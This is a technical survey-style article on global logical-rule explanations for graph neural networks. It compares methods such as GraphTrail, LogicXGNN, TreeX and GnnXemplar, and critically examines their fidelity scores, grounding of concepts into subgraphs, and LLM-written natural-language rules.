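The search works by artificial evolution. It starts with several populations of short random formulas. The program repeatedly samples formulas from each population, copies the sampled formula with the lowest loss, and changes the copy at random, for example by replacing an operator. Sometimes it swaps parts of two good formulas instead. The new formulas replace the oldest ones, and at the end the program returns the best formula from all the populations.

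A length penalty does not guarantee that a formula is easy to read. The rule "exactly two of house, wheel and grid" has a length of 20 in disjunctive normal form. With XOR, it can be almost half as long:

(house ∨ wheel ∨ grid) ⊕ (house ⊕ wheel ⊕ grid)

The left bracket is true if there is at least one shape, and the right if the number of shapes is odd. Exactly one bracket is true if and only if there are two shapes. The formula is only 11 long, but most people would have to work through the cases to see what it means. Geng and colleagues likewise consider an OR of ANDs more readable than GraphTrail's output.

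### How well the formulas match

Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues tested GraphTrail on the same four datasets as GLGExplainer. Each fidelity figure is an average over three runs:

| Dataset | GraphTrail's fidelity | Fidelity with random trees | Formula's accuracy | GNN's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MUTAG | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
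| NCI1 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

GraphTrail beat GLGExplainer on every dataset, by 39 points on BAMultiShapes and 8 to 15 points on the others. The 8-point lead on MUTAG means little, because it amounts to about three molecules in the test set and both methods varied by 9 or 10 points between runs.

On all four datasets, the formula agreed with the GNN more often than with the true labels. Both agreement rates are for the formula itself, unlike in the original GLGExplainer results, so this is better evidence that the formula describes the model and not just the data. However, the formula still disagreed with the GNN on more than a quarter of the molecules in Mutagenicity and NCI1.

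Fidelity rose with the number of trees available to the search and levelled off at around 50 for most datasets. The length penalty means a formula may use fewer, but 50 trees is still far more than the two to six clusters available in GLGExplainer. The trees' specificity probably explains part of the difference, since one chemical group can need several trees to cover its various surroundings. The amount of training data mattered less, and fidelity dropped only slightly when Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues cut the training set to as little as 5% of its original size.

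On Mutagenicity, they compared the structures in the formula with the eight substructures known to mark most of the dataset's mutagens, called toxicophores. They count six as recovered:

- aromatic nitro groups
- aromatic amines
- nitroso groups
- polycyclic aromatic systems
- azo-type groups
- unsubstituted heteroatom-bonded heteroatoms (two linked atoms other than carbon, such as nitrogen and oxygen, one of which carries only hydrogen)

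The last two do not appear in the formula. Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues include them because two of the structures that do appear could be extended into them, so a stricter count is four. Four is still a clear advance on GLGExplainer, which had found only nitro groups, and GraphTrail ran without any hint about what to look for. But people who knew the list matched the structures by eye, using drawings made from the trees, and some of the program's drawings were not valid molecules.

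GraphTrail's formula for MUTAG contained nitro groups and carbon rings, which fits the chemistry, while GLGExplainer missed the rings. On BAMultiShapes, GraphTrail found the house and the grid but did not fully recover the rule behind the labels. The GNN's accuracy was 0.94, so it may not have learned that rule exactly.

### A perfect score for a model that learned nothing

Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues also compared three kinds of GNN to test whether GraphTrail is robust. These are the results on BAMultiShapes:

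| GNN | GNN's accuracy | GraphTrail's fidelity | GLGExplainer's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| GIN | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Graph attention network (GAT) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The GAT in the last row classified no better than chance with all three ways of pooling the node embeddings. It most likely put every graph in the same class, so a constant rule would match it perfectly, and even GLGExplainer came close. The row looks like the best result for both methods unless it is read alongside the GAT's accuracy, which is in a different table in the paper's appendix.

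The GAT may have failed because it takes weighted averages, which can hide how many neighbours a node has. If all the nodes in a synthetic graph start with the same features, they all get the same embedding, and the GAT cannot tell a house from a grid. The computation trees still differ in shape, so GraphTrail's search would include thousands of distinctions that the GAT could not make.

Reporting the fidelity of the best constant rule next to each score would reveal such cases, because that rule would presumably also score 1.00 for this GAT. The GCN and GIN results are more informative, because a model must distinguish at least some of the shapes to reach an accuracy of 0.83 or 0.94 on this dataset.

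### Exact trees or readable subgraphs

People do not think in computation trees, which repeat the same atoms and bonds. The tree for the ring of three above has seven entries for three atoms, and each of the three bonds appears twice. With a third layer, the tree would have 15 entries. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) notes the same repetition in trees for attention networks, where some nodes also appear more often than others.

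GraphTrail therefore replaces each tree in the finished formula with a subgraph, choosing the neighbourhood that most often produces that tree in the data. Different neighbourhoods can produce the same tree, so the tree from the earlier example could be drawn as a ring of three or a ring of six, depending only on which is more common in the dataset. These structures are very different to a chemist, but the GNN computes the same embedding for an atom in either ring.

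Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues call this a dilemma between interpretability and faithfulness to the GNN's computation. A formula over trees matches what the GNN computes but is hard to read. A formula over subgraphs is readable, but replacing any subgraph with another that has the same trees would leave the fidelity unchanged. Fidelity therefore cannot be used to decide which subgraph is right, and in a sense neither is, because the GNN responds to the trees they share.

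The fidelity stays the same only if a computer checks for the trees. Suppose the drawing shows a ring of three, and a chemist applies the rule to a molecule with a ring of six. The molecule satisfies the formula because it contains the right tree, but the chemist rejects it because it does not contain the drawn structure.

The re-test exposed the same weakness in GLGExplainer. Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues replaced its clusters with single subgraphs, searched for those subgraphs in the test graphs, and reported how far fidelity fell. They did not report the same test for GraphTrail's own drawings.

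Geng and colleagues also found that GraphTrail's formulas varied considerably with the random seed. GraphTrail's developers confirmed this but added that the fidelity remains stable. They had criticised GLGExplainer because its formulas varied with the training data. Stable fidelity suggests that the search is reliable, but it also means that several different formulas fit the GNN about equally well, so a reader who sees only one may take its details too seriously.

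### Rules that cannot count

Like GLGExplainer's formulas, GraphTrail's cannot express how many times a concept occurs in a graph, as Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues acknowledge. GraphTrail counts how many times each tree occurs and uses the counts to calculate the Shapley values. But AND, OR, NOT and XOR work only with true and false, so the final formula can use only whether a tree is present.

The two carbon rings show what a formula loses by ignoring how many times each tree occurs. Every atom in them ended with the value 9, so a GNN that adds up its node values gets 27 for the ring of three and 54 for the ring of six. If it puts every graph with a total above 40 in class 1, it separates the two rings. No formula over computation trees can separate them, however long it is, because both rings contain the same single tree. Any such formula gives both rings the same answer and is wrong about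 one of them. A GNN that takes the mean gets 9 for both rings, so the formula would lose nothing here. But in a graph with several kinds of tree, the mean depends on their proportions, which the formula also ignores.

TreeX partly accounts for how many times a concept occurs. Lu and colleagues give each concept a score of $1 - e^{-M/\tau}$, where $M$ is the number of occurrences and τ is at most 1. With τ = 1, one occurrence scores 0.63, two score 0.86 and three score 0.95. The score distinguishes one nitro group from two, but hardly five from six, and with a smaller τ it levels off even sooner.

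## Rules tested in the form the reader sees, 2025 to 2026

GraphTrail's published fidelity scores are for formulas over computation trees, but readers see drawings in place of the trees. Geng and colleagues tested these drawings in their work on LogicXGNN, which they posted in March 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They argue that earlier methods search for formulas and score them in an abstract concept space, then show users subgraphs that may be impossible or unrepresentative. They propose a score for the rule as users see it and a method designed with that score in mind.

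### What goes wrong when a picture replaces a concept

GraphTrail's drawings can mislabel atoms because of a programming error. The program stores each computation tree twice, once with atom types and once with identification numbers. To draw a subgraph, it matches the nodes of the two versions by their position in a list, but the two lists can be in different orders, so an atom can get its neighbour's label. Some drawings showed a hydrogen atom in a ring, which is chemically impossible. A comment in GraphTrail's code marks the assumption that the orders match as incorrect.

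GraphTrail's developers told Geng and colleagues that they had redrawn the subgraphs by hand for their paper. The developers also pointed out that the error doesn't affect their fidelity scores, which they calculate from the trees. A drawing can therefore be wrong even when the fidelity score is high.

GLGExplainer illustrates each cluster with a real subgraph, but one subgraph can represent a mixed cluster poorly. In its rules for Mutagenicity, a subgraph for one class was part of a larger subgraph for the other, so any molecule with the larger subgraph contained both.

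### Data-grounded fidelity

Data-grounded fidelity is the class-weighted agreement between the finished rule and the GNN:

$$\text{Fid}_D = \frac{\sum_{G} w_{y(G)}\cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(G) = y(G)]}{\sum_{G} w_{y(G)}}$$

Here $y(G)$ is the GNN's class for test graph $G$, and $\hat{y}(G)$ is the rule's class. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and the weight $w$ is larger for the rarer class. Suppose the GNN puts 80 molecules in one class and 20 in the other, and the rule agrees on 60 of the 80 and 10 of the 20. Plain fidelity is 70%. If the weights make both classes count equally, data-grounded fidelity is the average of 75% and 50%, or 62.5%.

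To score GLGExplainer and GraphTrail, Geng and colleagues search each test graph for the drawn subgraphs and treat a concept as true if its subgraph occurs. They count a graph as an error if it satisfies both classes' rules or neither. This can greatly lower the score of GLGExplainer, which has a separate formula for each class, but it doesn't affect LogicXGNN, whose rules all come from a single decision tree that gives every graph exactly one class.

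### How LogicXGNN builds and grounds a rule

Each LogicXGNN concept combines the shape of a node's neighbourhood with the GNN's response to it. To encode the shape, the program takes the part of the graph that the GNN can reach from the node, ignoring all features. It converts this part into a hash, a short code that is the same for identical shapes.

For the response, the program averages the node embeddings of each training graph and trains a decision tree to predict the GNN's class from these averages. Each split in the tree tests whether one position in the embedding reaches a threshold. A few positions are usually enough. The program then applies the same thresholds to every node, recording a 1 for each threshold the node reaches and a 0 for each it doesn't. A concept consists of a hash and these 0s and 1s, and it is true of a graph if at least one node matches both.

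Another decision tree learns to predict the GNN's class from the concepts present in each graph. Each path through this tree becomes an AND clause, and the rule joins these clauses with OR. Users can shorten the rule by limiting the tree's depth. Geng and colleagues train this tree only on graphs that the GNN classified correctly. The training data therefore leave out the network's mistakes, which someone checking the model would want the rule to reproduce.

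The last step is grounding. Two concepts can have the same shape and differ only in the GNN's response, which a reader cannot see. For each such shape, a further decision tree learns to distinguish the concepts using only the input features. The program first sorts the nodes of the shape into orbits, which are groups of nodes that could swap places without changing the shape. The outer nodes of a three-armed star, for example, form one orbit. For a molecule, the program counts the atoms of each element in an orbit, so the tree can test whether the central atom is nitrogen or whether at least two of the outer atoms are oxygen. LogicXGNN also shows the most common real subgraphs for each concept.

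### The method on five small graphs

Geng and colleagues illustrate these steps with five graphs whose nodes are type A or B. Their one-layer GNN classifies all five correctly. The first decision tree uses only one position of the embedding, with a threshold of 0.18. In the table, "3B" means a node of type B with three neighbours.

| Graph | Nodes | Average embedding value | Concepts present | GNN's class |
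|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 3B, 1A, 1A, 1B | 0.125 | p1, p2, p4 | 0 |
| G2 | 4B, 1A, 1A, 1A, 1A | 0.120 | p1, p5 | 0 |
| G3 | 3A, 3A, 1A, 1A, 1A, 1B | 0.117 | p1, p2, p4 | 0 |
| G4 | 3A, 2A, 2B, 1A | 0.295 | p1, p3, p4 | 1 |
| G5 | 4A, 2A, 2B, 1A, 1B | 0.272 | p1, p2, p3, p6 | 1 |

The six concepts come from the number of neighbours and the threshold:

- p1: one neighbour, below the threshold
- p2: one neighbour, above it
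- p3: two neighbours, above it
- p4: three neighbours, below it
- p5: four neighbours, above it
- p6: four neighbours, below it

Only G4 and G5 contain p3, so the rule is p3 for class 1 and NOT p3 for class 0. No other concept has the same shape as p3, so its shape is enough to identify it. If the rule had used p1 or p2, the program would have needed a tree to separate them by node type (A for p1, B for p2). The finished rule, which a reader can check without running the GNN, assigns a graph to class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours and to class 0 otherwise.

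Both graphs in class 1 also contain a triangle, and the other three graphs do not, so the rule "contains a triangle" would have the same perfect fidelity. Fidelity alone therefore does not distinguish the two rules. The rule about two neighbours is the better explanation because a GNN with one layer cannot detect whether two neighbours are joined.

The definition of a shape includes the edges between a node's neighbours, but the example appears to ignore them, since it treats the centres of G2 and G5 as having the same shape. Under the definition, an atom in a ring of three and one in a ring of six have different shapes, even though a GNN gives them the same embedding if all the atoms are carbon. This helps a chemist, because one drawing no longer has to represent both rings, but it also lets the formula make distinctions that the network cannot.

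### Scores before and after grounding

Geng and colleagues trained GNNs on five datasets and scored the older methods both in concept space and in their grounded form. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | GLGExplainer: concepts / grounded | GraphTrail: concepts / grounded | LogicXGNN: grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 / 31.1 | 84.7 / 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 / no rules | 97.2 / 50.0 | 85.3 |
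| Mutagenicity | 62.2 / 39.0 | 73.9 / 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 / 9.6 | 68.7 / 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 53.5 / 0.0 | 66.7 / 35.4 | 74.2 |

GLGExplainer lost at least 23 points wherever it produced rules. Its scores near zero probably come from ambiguous graphs, as in the 2024 re-test.

GraphTrail's results are more mixed. On BAMultiShapes, Mutagenicity and NCI1, its grounded scores are only 6 to 12 points below the fidelities its developers published. The large drops came on BBBP and IMDB-BINARY, which were not in its original tests. On BAMultiShapes, LogicXGNN's three-point lead is smaller than GraphTrail's variation between runs.

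GraphTrail's 50% on BBBP is the score of a rule that gives every molecule the same class. GraphTrail produces a formula for one class and puts all graphs that don't match it in the other. None of its drawings for BBBP could occur in a real molecule, so the formula presumably matched no molecules and put them all in the same class. The formula over trees had scored 97% in concept space, so the loss of accuracy came from the drawings.

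Some features of the comparison favour LogicXGNN. GLGExplainer needs outside knowledge to define its concepts, and Geng and colleagues supplied it with concepts that LogicXGNN had learned. A GLGExplainer or GraphTrail concept is true only if one particular subgraph occurs, while a LogicXGNN concept is true if the graph contains a known example or satisfies the grounding rule. This flexibility is a strength of the method, but there is no concept-space score for LogicXGNN, so its loss from grounding is unknown. The table also gives LogicXGNN's best result over several tree depths, which would inflate its scores if the depth was chosen on the test graphs.

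High fidelity scores again need to be read alongside the model's accuracy. On BAMultiShapes, LogicXGNN had 100% fidelity to two kinds of GNN, but each GNN classified only 47.5% of the graphs correctly. On a much larger dataset of networks around users of the streaming site Twitch, its fidelity was about 60%, only ten percentage points above that of a rule that always predicts the same class. The older methods did not finish on the Twitch dataset within 12 hours.

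### Coverage, stability and validity

Geng and colleagues add three scores for the usefulness of the subgraphs. Validity is the share of subgraphs that occur in the real data. Coverage is the share of a class that the rule still classifies correctly without its invalid subgraphs. Stability is the number of subgraphs that appear in all three runs, divided by the number in the run with the most. If the runs produce five, six and six subgraphs and share three, stability is 50%.

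| Score | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, Mutagenicity (mutagenic / not) | 6% / 75% | 0% / 78% | 80% / 83% |
| Coverage, BBBP (class 0 / class 1) | no rules | 0% / 0% | 48% / 98% |
| Stability, Mutagenicity / BBBP | 40% / no rules | 38% / 20% | 67% / 60% |
| Validity, Mutagenicity / BBBP | 100% / no rules | 62% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

By the paper's own count, 62% of GraphTrail's subgraphs for Mutagenicity are chemically valid, but its introduction says that none are and that none matches an instance in the dataset. The claim about validity fits BBBP, where none were valid. The introduction also gives 66% as GraphTrail's concept-space fidelity on Mutagenicity, but 66% is its grounded score.

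LogicXGNN's validity is perfect by design because it takes all its subgraphs from the training data. Coverage is more informative because it shows that the rules handle one class of BBBP very well but fail on more than half of the other, a difference that the overall score of 85% does not show.

Stability is harder to interpret. LogicXGNN always gives the same result for the same GNN, but each run used a newly trained GNN, so its subgraphs changed because the networks did. A faithful explanation should change if the network has learned something different. Geng and colleagues also measured stability with five or six concepts per class, because they considered three too easy a test after their method was almost perfectly stable with that number.

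### The cost in length

An accurate rule can become long. Geng and colleagues say that LogicXGNN fully recovers the three-clause rule of the BAMultiShapes dataset at a tree depth of 10, but a tree of that depth can have up to 1,024 clauses, each with ten conditions.

At depth 5, the printed formulas have ten clauses for class 0 and eight for class 1, and their concepts have numbers as high as p4495. Geng and colleagues identify p52 ∧ p55 with "house and wheel" and p280 ∧ p113 with "wheel and grid". The second pair is weak evidence, because the formula for class 1 contains both of these clauses:

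- p280 ∧ ¬p204 ∧ ¬p698 ∧ ¬p1817 ∧ p113
- p280 ∧ ¬p204 ∧ ¬p698 ∧ ¬p1817 ∧ ¬p113

Together they put a graph in class 1 whether or not it contains p113. So the formula does not require both shapes, although the clause with p113 seems to.

The clause count also leaves out the grounding rules. On BBBP, the concept p36 has a fixed shape and two alternative sets of conditions. The first requires an oxygen atom at a certain position and at least one carbon-oxygen bond in a certain group of bonds. The second requires that the position hold no oxygen and that the group contain at least two carbon-oxygen bonds and no carbon-nitrogen bonds. A reader has to check the shape and these conditions to decide whether a single symbol is true.

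Geng and colleagues shortened the rules in their figures by limiting the depth to 2. For mutagenic molecules, this gave (¬p2 ∧ p20) ∨ (p2 ∧ ¬p38). The fidelity of 81% is the best over all depths, so this formula's fidelity may be lower.

Later work suggests that node classification may not need such long rules. In August 2026, Cavalcante and Rocha reported up to 83.8% fewer rules than LogicXGNN and up to 30.2% higher fidelity. This comparison does not involve the method Geng and colleagues tested, because they had only sketched a version for single nodes.

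### Rebuilding the model's scores from rules

A rule for a class can match the GNN's answer without showing how close the decision was. Lu and colleagues therefore use rules to rebuild the logits, the raw scores the GNN gives every class before it picks the highest. Their method, TreeX, keeps the GNN's message-passing layers and final classifier. It replaces only the pooling of node embeddings between them, using what they call a rule-to-graph readout.

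Each TreeX concept is a cluster of embeddings, and the cluster's centre serves as the concept's vector. NOT reverses the sign of the vector, OR takes a weighted average, and AND takes a weighted sum, so every rule has its own vector. For a new graph, TreeX computes a weighted sum of the vectors of the rules that apply and passes it to the GNN's classifier. Training sets these weights so that the resulting scores are as close as possible to the GNN's original scores.

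This makes it possible to measure a rule's contribution by leaving the rule out. On Mutagenicity, leaving out the most important rule lowered the rebuilt score of the predicted class by 1.91 on average and raised the other score by 1.88. NOT mattered most on a synthetic dataset whose four classes were graphs with a house, with a ring of five nodes, with both, and with neither. One TreeX rule for the last class, ¬P2 ∧ ¬P5 ∧ ¬P7, required only that three concepts be absent, and 99.6% of the training graphs that satisfied it belonged to that class. When Lu and colleagues removed NOT from the method, the match between its probabilities and the GNN's fell from 92% to 72%.

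TreeX's rules gave the same class as the GNN on 89% of test graphs in BAMultiShapes, 80% in Mutagenicity and 74% in NCI1. Lu and colleagues compare these figures with LogicXGNN's as if the two measures were equivalent, but TreeX's measure does not weight the classes. TreeX also explained a different GNN, which was 100% accurate on BAMultiShapes, while the one LogicXGNN explained was 80.5% accurate. To recognise concepts in a new graph, TreeX runs the GNN and finds the nearest clusters. Its scores therefore measure rules over clusters, and no one has yet applied the test that LogicXGNN introduced to TreeX's drawings.

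The tested version also ignores how often a concept occurs. Whether the presence score can distinguish one nitro group from two depends on the setting τ. All five experiments used τ = 0.001, at which a single occurrence already scores almost exactly 1.

A reader cannot work out a class from TreeX's rules by hand. One rule for BAMultiShapes amounts to "a house, and a wheel or a grid". This rule is also true of graphs with all three shapes, which belong to the other class. Whether TreeX classifies those graphs correctly depends on the other rules, the weights and the classifier.

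### Building the rule into the model

Niu and colleagues object to any explanation that imitates a trained model, because the imitation may work differently from the model. Their graph concept bottleneck computes the class from a weighted sum of concept scores, so explaining it doesn't require an imitation.

The concepts are computation trees, selected by how informative each one is about the class. A concept's target score is the number of times its tree occurs in the graph, divided by the length of the vector of all the concepts' counts. If a graph contains one tree three times, another four times, and no others, the scores are 3/5 and 4/5, because the vector (3, 4) has length 5. The GNN is trained to output these scores and to classify correctly.

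Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. On MUTAG, the best version classified 93.6% of molecules correctly, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary GIN. On DHFR, a set of molecules tested against the enzyme dihydrofolate reductase, the figures were 86.1% and 82.6%. Two of the most important concepts for DHFR were ring structures that biochemists already knew to be active against the enzyme.

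The weights can also be edited. Changing the weights of the two ring concepts together corrected 15 errors and caused 8 new ones. Changing each separately corrected 11 and 8 errors, or 19 in total. The experiment therefore does not support the conclusion by Niu and colleagues that the concepts work in combination. They base it on the claim that the joint change did better than the sum of the separate changes.

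A weighted sum can sometimes be converted into a rule. Ragno, in *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, gives the example of a model that answers yes if $5x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 - 2.5$ is above zero, where each concept $x_i$ is 0 or 1. The first concept is enough alone, since 5 exceeds 2.5. The second and third are enough only together, since each adds 2. The model is therefore equivalent to the rule $x_1 ∨ (x_2 ∧ x_3)$. The conversion requires inputs that are only 0 or 1 and weights that are not negative.

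Ragno and colleagues used layers of this kind to build a complete GNN, LogiX-GIN. Its rules can count neighbours, as in "the node is blue and has at least two red neighbours". They acknowledge that the rules cannot express more than counts of neighbours, and that training is slow because the network first has to copy an ordinary GNN one layer at a time.

In *Beyond Message Passing* (February 2026), several of the LogicXGNN researchers drop the neural network, saying that explanations added afterwards "inherently lack faithfulness". They keep LogicXGNN's hashes and orbits but train decision trees directly on the data. The rules are therefore the model itself, and there is no separate network whose behaviour they have to match. In *Subgraph Concept Networks* (2026), Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues keep the GNN but have it form clusters for subgraphs and whole graphs as well as for nodes.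 They argue that pooling otherwise obscures the link between a node's concept and the class of the graph.

### Rules that provably hold

Every fidelity score measures agreement on a sample. A fifth of the Mutagenicity dataset is about 870 molecules, and a rule that matched the GNN on all of them could still fail on the next one. A perfect score would make an error rate above about 0.35% unlikely for molecules from the same source, but it would guarantee nothing about other kinds of molecule.

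Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, look for rules that they can prove sound. A rule is sound if, on every possible dataset, the GNN predicts everything the rule implies, so one counterexample makes it unsound. The GNN may also make predictions that a sound rule does not cover.

Morris and Horrocks study GNNs that average over neighbours and have no negative weights, and find that averaging severely limits which rules can be sound. Suppose the rule "anyone who advises a graduate student is a professor" is sound for such a GNN. The GNN must then predict "professor" for someone who advises one graduate student and 999 other people, even though graduate students make up only a thousandth of the average. Morris and Horrocks prove that, because this share can be arbitrarily small, the GNN must also predict "professor" when it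 is zero. The simpler rule "anyone who advises someone is a professor" is therefore sound too.

In general, sound rules of this type reduce to conditions on a node's own labels and on whether it has any connection of a given kind. This makes them easy to check. For each candidate rule, Morris and Horrocks build the smallest dataset that satisfies its conditions and run the GNN on it once. If the GNN makes the rule's prediction, the rule holds for every dataset. But the number of candidates grows exponentially, and it reached 383,670 for rules with up to four conditions on LUBM, a dataset about universities.

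Some of the proven rules were absurd. One GNN had learned that everything is a publication. Publications in LUBM have no incoming connections, so the network had apparently learned to classify anything as a publication when there was no evidence for another class. GNNs of this type still classified 91.5% of the test cases correctly, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the fault. Another proven rule was that any department that is also an undergraduate student and advises someone is a full professor. This rule holds for the GNN but will never apply to a real case.

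Morris and Horrocks can also construct a sound rule for any single prediction by listing everything around the node that the GNN takes as input, including the exact number of neighbours. On LUBM, these rules had 25 conditions on average. Using a simpler sound rule wherever one existed reduced the average to 11.

The gap between agreement and proof was widest on a dataset built from simple symmetry rules, such as "if X is related to Y, then Y is related to X". The GNNs classified every test case correctly, so their predictions matched these rules on that sample, but Morris and Horrocks found an average of only 0.4 sound rules per network. They conclude that GNNs that take a sum or a maximum may be better where proof is necessary.

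Cavalcante and Rocha prove their explanations of individual nodes but not their global rules. They explain simple graph convolution, a GNN without nonlinear steps between its layers, in which every word in a paper or its neighbours adds a fixed amount to each topic's score. Suppose four words contribute 3, 2, 1 and −2 to the predicted topic's lead over its only rival. If the first word stays, the lead is at least 3 − 2 = 1 even if the other two supporting words are removed, so the first word alone guarantees the prediction.

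The conditions in the global rules have the form "this word appears in the node's explanation, at a distance of two steps". To check one for a new paper, a reader must first compute the paper's explanation. That computation starts from the network's prediction, so the reader needs the prediction before applying the rule that is supposed to explain it.

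## Natural-language rules written by language models, 2025 to 2026

A language model can describe a pattern in ordinary English without a fixed list of concepts. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used language models to write global rules for trained networks, including GNNs with too many features to explain with a drawing or a short formula. These rules are easy to read, but a fluent rule can be wrong about the network, and readers can't detect the error from the wording alone.

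### An early test on neurons

In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. To score each description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text, and compared the predictions with the real activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8.

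The evaluation treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the test examples that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the examples that activated the neurons. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on a sentence with "Wednesday" and on one about Philadelphia, but not on one with "Thursday".

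The original scores had missed such errors because five of the ten texts were the ones that activated the neuron most and the other five were random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%.

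Huang and colleagues also replaced a neuron's value with its value on another input, to see if the model's output changed as the description implied. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the descriptions suggested. They also consider English too vague for such descriptions. Even "years between 2000 and 2003" leaves unclear whether 2000 and 2003 are included.

### Choosing exemplars

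One way to remove the vagueness is to have the language model write a program before it writes a sentence. GnnXemplar, which Armgaan, Jain and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, does this for node classification. It looks for groups of similar embeddings, as GLGExplainer does, and describes them in terms people use, as GCNeuron does. Its name comes from exemplar theory, the psychological theory that people classify new things by comparing them with typical examples they remember.

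The first step is to find typical nodes, or exemplars. Every training node names its *k* nearest neighbours in the embedding space, counting only nodes that the GNN puts in the same class. A node's reverse nearest neighbours are the nodes that name it. A node that many others name lies in a dense region and can represent them. Here is an example with eight nodes and *k* = 2:

| Node | Names | Named by |
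|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, C, D, E |
| B | A, G | A, F, G, H |
| C | A, D | A, D, E, F, G |
| D | A, C | C |
| E | A, C | nobody |
| F | B, C | H |
| G | B, C | B |
| H | B, F | nobody |

Finding the set of exemplars that covers the most nodes is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly on every large graph. GnnXemplar uses a greedy method that repeatedly adds the exemplar covering the most nodes not yet covered. In the example, the method starts with C, which covers five nodes. A would then add two (B and C) and B would add one (H), so the method picks A. Together, C and A cover seven of the eight nodes, whereas A and B would have covered all eight.

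The greedy method can't do much worse than this. Suppose the best set has *b* exemplars. At every step, at least one of them would close at least 1/*b* of the gap between the current coverage and the best coverage, and the greedy choice is at least as good. With two exemplars, each step at least halves the gap, so at most a quarter remains after two steps and the method covers at least six of the eight nodes. As *b* grows, the largest possible remaining gap, as a share of the best coverage, is $(1 - 1/b)^b$, which rises toward $1/e$, or about 37%. The greedy method therefore achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best coverage.

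This guarantee assumes a fixed number of exemplars. In their experiments, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues set *k* to 5 and added exemplars until the exemplars covered 95% of the nodes. In the example, the greedy method would then need a third exemplar, although two are enough, so a poor early choice makes the explanation longer. The guarantee also covers only the choice of exemplars, not the correctness of the rules about them.

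Comparing all pairs of nodes is slow on a large graph, so the method can collect names from a random sample of nodes. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues prove that the sample needed does not grow with the graph. By their formula, about 3,000 nodes are enough to estimate, with 95% confidence, the share of a node's class that names it to within 0.05. But this margin is very wide, since the average share is only 0.0005 in a class of 10,000 where every node names five others. Their experiments are more convincing. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, using all the nodes took 690 seconds and did not significantly improve fidelity over a sample of 5% to 10%.

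### Writing a test and correcting it

For each exemplar, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) writes a Python function that should return "true" for the exemplar's reverse neighbours and "false" for other nodes. The prompt includes a sample of both kinds of node. For each sampled node, it lists the node's features, the classes that the GNN predicted for the nodes around it, and how much those surrounding nodes' features differ from the exemplar's. The prompt describes the surrounding nodes only through averages and percentages, so it stays short even if a node has thousands of neighbours.

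The program runs the function on the sample and shows the language model the nodes the function got wrong. The model suggests a change and writes a new version. This repeats until the function is at least 95% accurate on nodes held back for checking or five rounds have passed. The model then translates the function into a sentence. The rule for a class is an OR of the functions for its exemplars.

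An example in the published prompts shows why the checking matters. The Questions dataset is a network of users of the question-and-answer site Yandex Q, and the task is to predict who will stay active. An early function for inactive users required one feature to be above 3 and at least half of the user's neighbours to be inactive. It correctly rejected all the negative examples but accepted only 46% of the positive ones. The language model claimed that the function was too lenient and recommended raising the required share of inactive neighbours to 70%. This change cannot help the function accept more positive examples, because a stricter condition never accepts a node that the looser one rejected. Running the revised function would reveal the mistake.

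When Armgaan, Jain and colleagues asked for each rule in a single attempt, fidelity fell on every dataset and varied more between runs. Choosing exemplars at random also lowered fidelity. More information did not always help. On WikiCS, fidelity rose from 0.72 with *k* = 1 to 0.78 with *k* = 5, but fell to 0.69 with *k* = 100. Fidelity on WikiCS also fell when the language model received 100 or more examples per round instead of 20.

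### What the fidelity scores measure

Armgaan, Jain and colleagues tested GnnXemplar on eight datasets against three older methods:

| Dataset | GnnXemplar | GNNInterpreter | GCNeuron | GLGExplainer | GNN's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAGCora | 0.83 | not applicable | 0.51 | no formula | 0.74 |
| Citeseer | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no formula | 0.66 |
| WikiCS | 0.78 | not applicable | out of memory | out of memory | 0.78 |
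| ogbn-arxiv | 0.84 | not applicable | out of memory | out of memory | 0.63 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.82 | not applicable | 0.56 | no formula | 0.46 |
| Questions | 0.92 | not applicable | out of memory | out of memory | 0.97 |
| Minesweeper | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

The older methods did badly, but they were designed for classifying whole graphs. To adapt them, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues treated each node's surroundings as a separate graph. They also had to join the patterns from GNNInterpreter and GCNeuron with OR, since neither method produces a rule for a class. GNNInterpreter's patterns require exact matches, which are meaningless when features are continuous numbers. The results show that these methods don't transfer to large networks with many features. A comparison with an ordinary decision tree trained on the same information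 about each node would better test the language model's contribution.

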